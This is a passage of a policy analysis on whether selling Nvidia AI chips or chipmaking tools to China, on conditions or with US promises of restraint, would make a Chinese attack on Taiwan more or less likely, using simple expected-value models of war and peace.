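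This was only a partial test of Thompson's plan, which would offer China Nvidia's best chips and access to TSMC. A better offer might have tempted Beijing more, but Washington could still have withdrawn it. Nvidia stopped selling the H200 in China within a year of its approval. If sales can restore China's dependence, they probably have to start soon. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that once China can make state-of-the-art chips, making it depend on Taiwan again may be impossible.

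### What three million H200s would do

McGuire also estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Under the same estimate, if four large Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data center nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating anywhere at the time.

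McGuire's date is easy to check. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the sale would provide three million H100-equivalents. In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, half of them Ascend 910Cs and half 950s, and four million 950s in 2027. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, its output would be

1 million × 0.76 + 1 million × 0.51 ≈ 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026

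4 million × 0.51 ≈ 2.0 million H100-equivalents in 2027

Huawei would pass three million in 2028, when its more powerful Ascend 960 should be widely available. In McGuire's median scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, which could delay the date to 2029. Epoch AI's estimate for 2028, about one million H100-equivalents using only Chinese memory, also suggests 2029 or later.

The sale would narrow the gap in new compute from 26-fold to about fivefold. If three million of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents went to China, 20 million would be left for everyone else, and China would get 3.9 million from Nvidia and Huawei together.

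Access to H200s could calm Beijing or merely strengthen it, depending on why Beijing might attack. In the earlier comparison of dates for a war, each percentage point in China's chance of winning added 1.5 to the value of war for Beijing. Losing the AI chips it is now denied, if it had them, would subtract about 1.2. H200s would therefore make war more attractive if they raised China's chance of winning by more than about 0.8 percentage points, unless they also made Beijing less afraid of what peace would bring.

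Suppose that the H200s raise China's chance of winning in 2027 by two points. War in 2027 is then worth 1.8 more than before:

2 × 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.8

In one case in the earlier comparison, China's leaders attacked in 2027 because they rated war at −20 and expected peace to be worse, at −25, because of American coercion. Having the H200s would raise the value of war to −18.2, but if it also made them less afraid of coercion, so that they rated peace at −15, they would no longer attack. In another case, they attacked because their chance of winning was 80 percent and falling, which made war worth 10 and peace worth 0. The chips would raise the value of war to 11.8 and give them no new reason to hold back.

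Selling chips to China could calm a government that feared American AI, but it would help one that simply saw a good chance to take Taiwan. China's leaders show little sign of that fear in public, so for now selling them chips would probably strengthen Beijing more than calm it. If they became much more afraid of American AI, the sales would do more to prevent a war.

### Free sales of chips and tools

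Selling China both AI chips and chipmaking tools would do the most to remove the pressure on Beijing to act soon, because China would no longer expect to fall further behind. Chinese fabs with EUV machines could make much better chips, but would still need ASML to service the machines. Beijing would have more to lose from acting against Taiwan while it relied on foreign suppliers, but it could also build a much stronger military by the 2030s.

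People who favor freer sales usually give commercial reasons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in an interview that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, he says American policy "has already largely backfired." Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026) reports that Huang sounded more cautious after the Megaspeed scandal. Makers of chipmaking tools have also warned that controls threaten their business, but SemiAnalysis found that customers outside China made up for their lost sales within a few quarters.

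### Sales conditional on peace in the strait

Washington could also agree to sell chips as long as China didn't use force against Taiwan. Thompson proposes something close to this, making chip access part of a broader agreement with China.

All chip sales already depend on peace to some extent, because Washington would certainly stop selling to a country it was fighting. A formal condition would matter more for a quarantine, where the American response is less certain. Suppose the chips are worth 0.6 percent of GDP a year to China and a quarantine would cost it 3 percent of GDP in lost trade. Losing the chips as well would raise the cost of a quarantine by a fifth, but the cost of a major war by only about a fiftieth.

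Beijing would readily believe the threat to stop sales but might not trust the promise to continue them. A future president or Congress could break the deal even while the strait was at peace, and American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2025. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as force, since Beijing would describe a quarantine of Taiwan as law enforcement.

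Renting chips to China would suit this policy better than selling them. After an attack, China could keep using chips in its own data centers, but the owners of data centers in Malaysia or the United States could cut off Chinese customers the same day. However, the November 2026 rule restricts these rentals, and Beijing may not want to rely on compute that Washington can switch off.

### Promises of restraint

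Washington could combine any of these policies with a promise about how it would use its own AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could commit itself not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it had AI that would easily let it do so. They see several reasons why rivals might not believe it:

- **More power.** A country with a decisive advantage might shrug off penalties that would hurt it badly today, such as a damaged reputation or lost money.
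- **Changing leaders.** Even if today's leaders mean what they say, their successors might not, and great power could change the aims of the leaders themselves.
- **Imitation.** Paying a high price to look peaceful proves little. An aggressive government would have even more to gain by avoiding an early war, so it would pay the same price and attack later.
- **Secrecy.** China would have to be sure that the United States had no hidden data centers running more dangerous AI.

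Patell and Guest suggest making the United States lose something valuable if it breaks its promise. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a country with very powerful AI might not miss the chips, or might take them back by force. Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties like those in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

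A promise may not have to be fully convincing. Suppose that Chinese leaders are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, put the chance that it will use it to harm China at 90 percent and the resulting loss at 100, and think a war would remove half of the danger. They would then expect a war to spare them

0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45

which is more than the 40 they expect to lose by fighting, so they attack. If American promises lowered the 90 percent to 70, a war would spare them only 35, and they would not.

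A promise from Washington to respect China's survival would not reassure Beijing if Beijing mainly feared losing its chance to take Taiwan. To ease that fear, Washington would have to promise not to use its AI to defend the island, which would make an invasion more tempting.

Promises about Taiwan itself have sometimes worked, as when Washington assured Beijing in 1962 that it would not support a Nationalist invasion of the mainland. Beijing could soon see whether Washington was keeping its word. It would be much harder for Beijing to check a promise about how the United States would use AI it has not yet built.
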